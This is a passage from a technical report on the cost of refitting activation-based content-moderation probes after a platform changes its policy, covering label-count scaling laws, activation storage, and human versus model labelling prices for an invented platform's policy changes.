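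The policy-violation task is also more demanding than the task for a Weapon sales probe, which has to learn only one category. It covers 46 clauses from three taxonomies, and each piece of content appears twice, once with a clause it breaks and once with a clause it doesn't, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising harmful content. With enough labels, Wu and Wei's probes did much better than those Sadhu and colleagues trained on paired rules, which scored at most 0.670. But Wu and Wei used the same clauses in training and testing, so their result doesn't show that a probe can apply a clause that wasn't in its training data.

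The number of labels needed also depends on the monitored model. Qwen2.5 needed the most of the five families. With the truth-task constants for the newer Qwen3.5 family, a model of the same size would have an error of about 0.11 at 1,000 labels instead of 0.32. Chat training also lowers the error. Wu and Wei tested last-token probes on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, and the laws fitted on the base models overestimated the error in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average.

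An exemption is less likely to be easy, because a nude medical photograph and a non-medical one can differ as little as the two examples in one of Wu and Wei's pairs. Wu and Wei's label counts also assume equal numbers of positives and negatives. The Graphic injury probe has 1,700 positives and 17,700 negatives, and it is unclear whether that is equivalent to 19,400 balanced labels or closer to 3,400. The policy-violation formula gives an error of 0.11 for 19,400 labels and 0.18 for 3,400.

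A platform also cares about how many violations it misses at a low false positive rate, which AUROC doesn't measure directly. On four of the tasks, the laws fit this miss rate about as well as they fit error, but policy violation was not one of those tasks.

More labels eventually stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about a quarter of their data and found that using more did not improve it. They also found that scores from a fine-tuned classifier worked about as well as their original labels. How a team chooses its examples can matter too. Wu and Wei chose theirs at random, whereas Google reported needing fewer labels because it had experts label the most confusing cases.

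No published law covers a probe that starts from its old weights. Every probe in the study started from scratch, and the label law assumes an error of 0.5 before the first label. The old nudity probe starts with a much lower error because most labels are the same under version 2. A single curve for overall error could hide slow progress on the posts whose labels changed.

The starting weights of a regularised logistic regression make no difference if training runs to convergence, because there is only one best solution. Old weights can help only if the team stops early or adds a penalty for moving away from them. The useful carry-over is usually the old labels that still hold, which count towards D without new labelling.

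Fitting a probe takes seconds, so a team can measure its own learning curve by training the probe on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 of the new labels and testing each version on the changed posts. If the error barely changes between 1,000 and 2,000, buying another 1,000 labels of the same kind is probably a waste.

### Storing activations

To avoid running the model again at every refit, the platform can store its activations. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. One averaged vector per layer, at two bytes per number, takes:

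20,000 examples × 46 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 7.5 GB

Keeping every token multiplies this by the length of the examples:

| Layers stored | One averaged vector per example | Every token, at 500 tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.16 GB | 82 GB |
| All 46 | 7.5 GB | 3.8 TB |

Storing token-averaged vectors from every layer is a sensible default, because they fit on any laptop and let the team try another layer if a refit fails. They can't support a probe that scores individual tokens, because averaging discards the vector for each token. If the team wants such a probe, rerunning the model for an hour and a half may be easier than storing 3.8 TB of per-token vectors.

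Stored activations remain valid only while the monitored model, the prompt and the chosen layers stay the same. Even light fine-tuning of the model makes them out of date, and so does a change to the fixed text around each post. Each file should therefore record the model version, the full prompt template, the layers and how the software combined activations across tokens.

A policy revision by itself doesn't invalidate the saved activations, because the posts haven't changed. The model only has to process new examples. The exception is a probe whose prompt contains the category's definition. When the definition changes, so does the prompt, and the model has to process all 20,000 examples again.

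### What a label costs

Published prices vary widely with the kind of content and the amount of work. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid crowdworkers to label TikTok comments for hate speech. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) had three crowdworkers mark the opinions in each text. *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) had crowdworkers write captions and explanations for memes. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professional reviewers on videos, using at most the first minute of each.

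| Work | People, per item | Models, per item |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in comments | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Opinions in a text, three people each | £0.41 | up to $0.0025 on the team's own servers; about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Captions and explanations for memes | $0.55 | less than $0.01 |
| Risky content in short videos | $0.65 | $0.02 to $0.31 |

The hate speech label is closest to a simple yes or no. Each meme took three minutes, which suggests how much a written reason adds to the price. In the video study, images or video accounted for most of each model's cost, so text-only prices are a poor guide for a platform that reviews photographs.

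Rejected work raises the price of usable examples. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* paid crowdworkers $41 per 100 examples, but so many were unusable that 100 usable examples cost $93, compared with $69 from carefully recruited students. The meme study kept the work of only 70 of its 300 crowdworkers.

A team can estimate the price of model labels from a provider's price list. Suppose each request contains 3,000 tokens of policy and a 500-token post, and each answer is 100 tokens long. At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, with the half-price discount for requests that can wait, a label costs about $0.002 with Claude Haiku 4.5, $0.008 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.02 with Claude Fable 5.1. Long reasoning that brought the answer to 2,000 tokens would raise the Opus price to about $0.027.

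People are still needed alongside models. In the video study, professional reviewers scored an F1 of 0.98, and the models scored 0.86 to 0.91. Those models are now old, and a senior colleague scored the reviewers by checking their work, which may have favoured them.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* that models reduced human work at TikTok by 85% for improper promotional content, 52% for clickbait and 27% for sexually suggestive content. A label from a commercial model cost 34% to 51% as much as a human label, and one from a model on TikTok's own servers cost 6.8% as much.

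The published savings match the formula h(1 − m), where h is the share of human work replaced and m is the model's price as a fraction of the human cost. For sexually suggestive content and the cheaper model, that gives 0.27 × 0.932, or 25%. The formula counts the model's cost only for the videos it takes over. If the model had to process every video to find those, the saving would be h − m, and sexually suggestive content would cost 7–24% more with a commercial model than with human work alone.

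### The running example, change by change

Each count below covers a single change to the invented platform's policy. The count of expert labels includes every post in the 2,000-post golden set whose label is in doubt. Experts also check 300 of the training labels that changed, or all of them if fewer than 300 changed.

| Change | Old examples to review | Expert labels | Probes to refit | Tests to repeat |
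|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a category | 0 | 0 | None | A software check that old identifiers still match |
| Merging weapon and drug sales | 0 | 0 | One, or none if both old probes stay | Combined false positive rate; misses for weapons and for drugs |
| Splitting Violence, no clause records | 3,000 | 800 | Two | Each new category, with errors on its sibling counted separately |
| Splitting Violence, with clause records | 600 | 800 | Two | As above |
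| Narrowing nudity to exempt medical images | 2,000 | 700 | One | Medical images; pornography staged in a clinic |
| Widening nudity to include drawings | 1,800 of the 18,000 in doubt | 1,650 | One | Nude drawings; harmless drawings |

The 1,800 examples for widening are the 1,500 shortlisted posts plus 300 others chosen at random. The next table shows the cost of the reviews at the professional, crowdworker and Claude Opus 5.5 rates. None of the studies gives a price for policy experts, so the table uses an assumed rate of $2 per label, which is two minutes at $60 an hour.

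| Change | Reviewers at $0.65 | Crowdworkers at $0.083 | Model at $0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming or merging | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Splitting, no clause records | $3,550 | $1,849 | $1,624 |
| Splitting, with clause records | $1,990 | $1,650 | $1,605 |
| Narrowing | $2,700 | $1,566 | $1,416 |
| Widening | $4,470 | $3,449 | $3,314 |

Making the last three changes together, as in version 2, costs $8,160 at the professional rate. That is $1,000 less than making them one at a time, because experts review the golden set's 500 violent posts once instead of twice. If 50 drawings are too few, finding another 450 adds about $2,900, assuming one in ten posts checked qualifies. Computing all the activations takes about two hours on a GPU, which costs about $10 at an assumed $5 an hour.

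Renaming and exact merging cost almost nothing, whatever the price of a review, but how much clause records save depends heavily on that price. They reduce the cost of the split by 44% with professional reviewers, 11% with crowdworkers and about 1% with a model. In the experiment by Ruggeri and colleagues, labellers who recorded clauses took two and a half times as long. At that rate, records for 2,400 posts would add about $2,340 to the cost of the original labelling and save only $1,560 on one split. The records would need to help with a second revision to recover their cost, unless moderators can record clauses faster than those labellers did.

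Model labels also make it cheaper to search the old negatives after a category is widened. A model could label all 18,000 for $144. At the error rates assumed earlier for such a search, people would then check about 225 flagged posts for another $146. Adding a random check of 300 unflagged posts would keep the total under $500, compared with $1,170 for having people review a shortlist and $11,700 for having them review every old negative.

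The expert labels are harder to reduce. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* describes Pinterest's rule that a labelling model must pass a test on expert-labelled posts before launch and periodically on new ones. Cheaper reviews by a model therefore still depend on paid experts. At $2 a label, experts account for about three quarters of the cost of widening, even with professional reviewers. If experts cost no more than reviewers, the split without clause records becomes the most expensive change, at $2,470 against $2,243 for widening.

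A platform that expects to revise its nudity policy several times could have experts record facts about each golden-set post, such as whether it shows nudity, a drawing or a medical setting. If a later rule uses only those facts, the golden set would need no new expert labels. Similarly, GAVEL's rules can change without retraining its detector.
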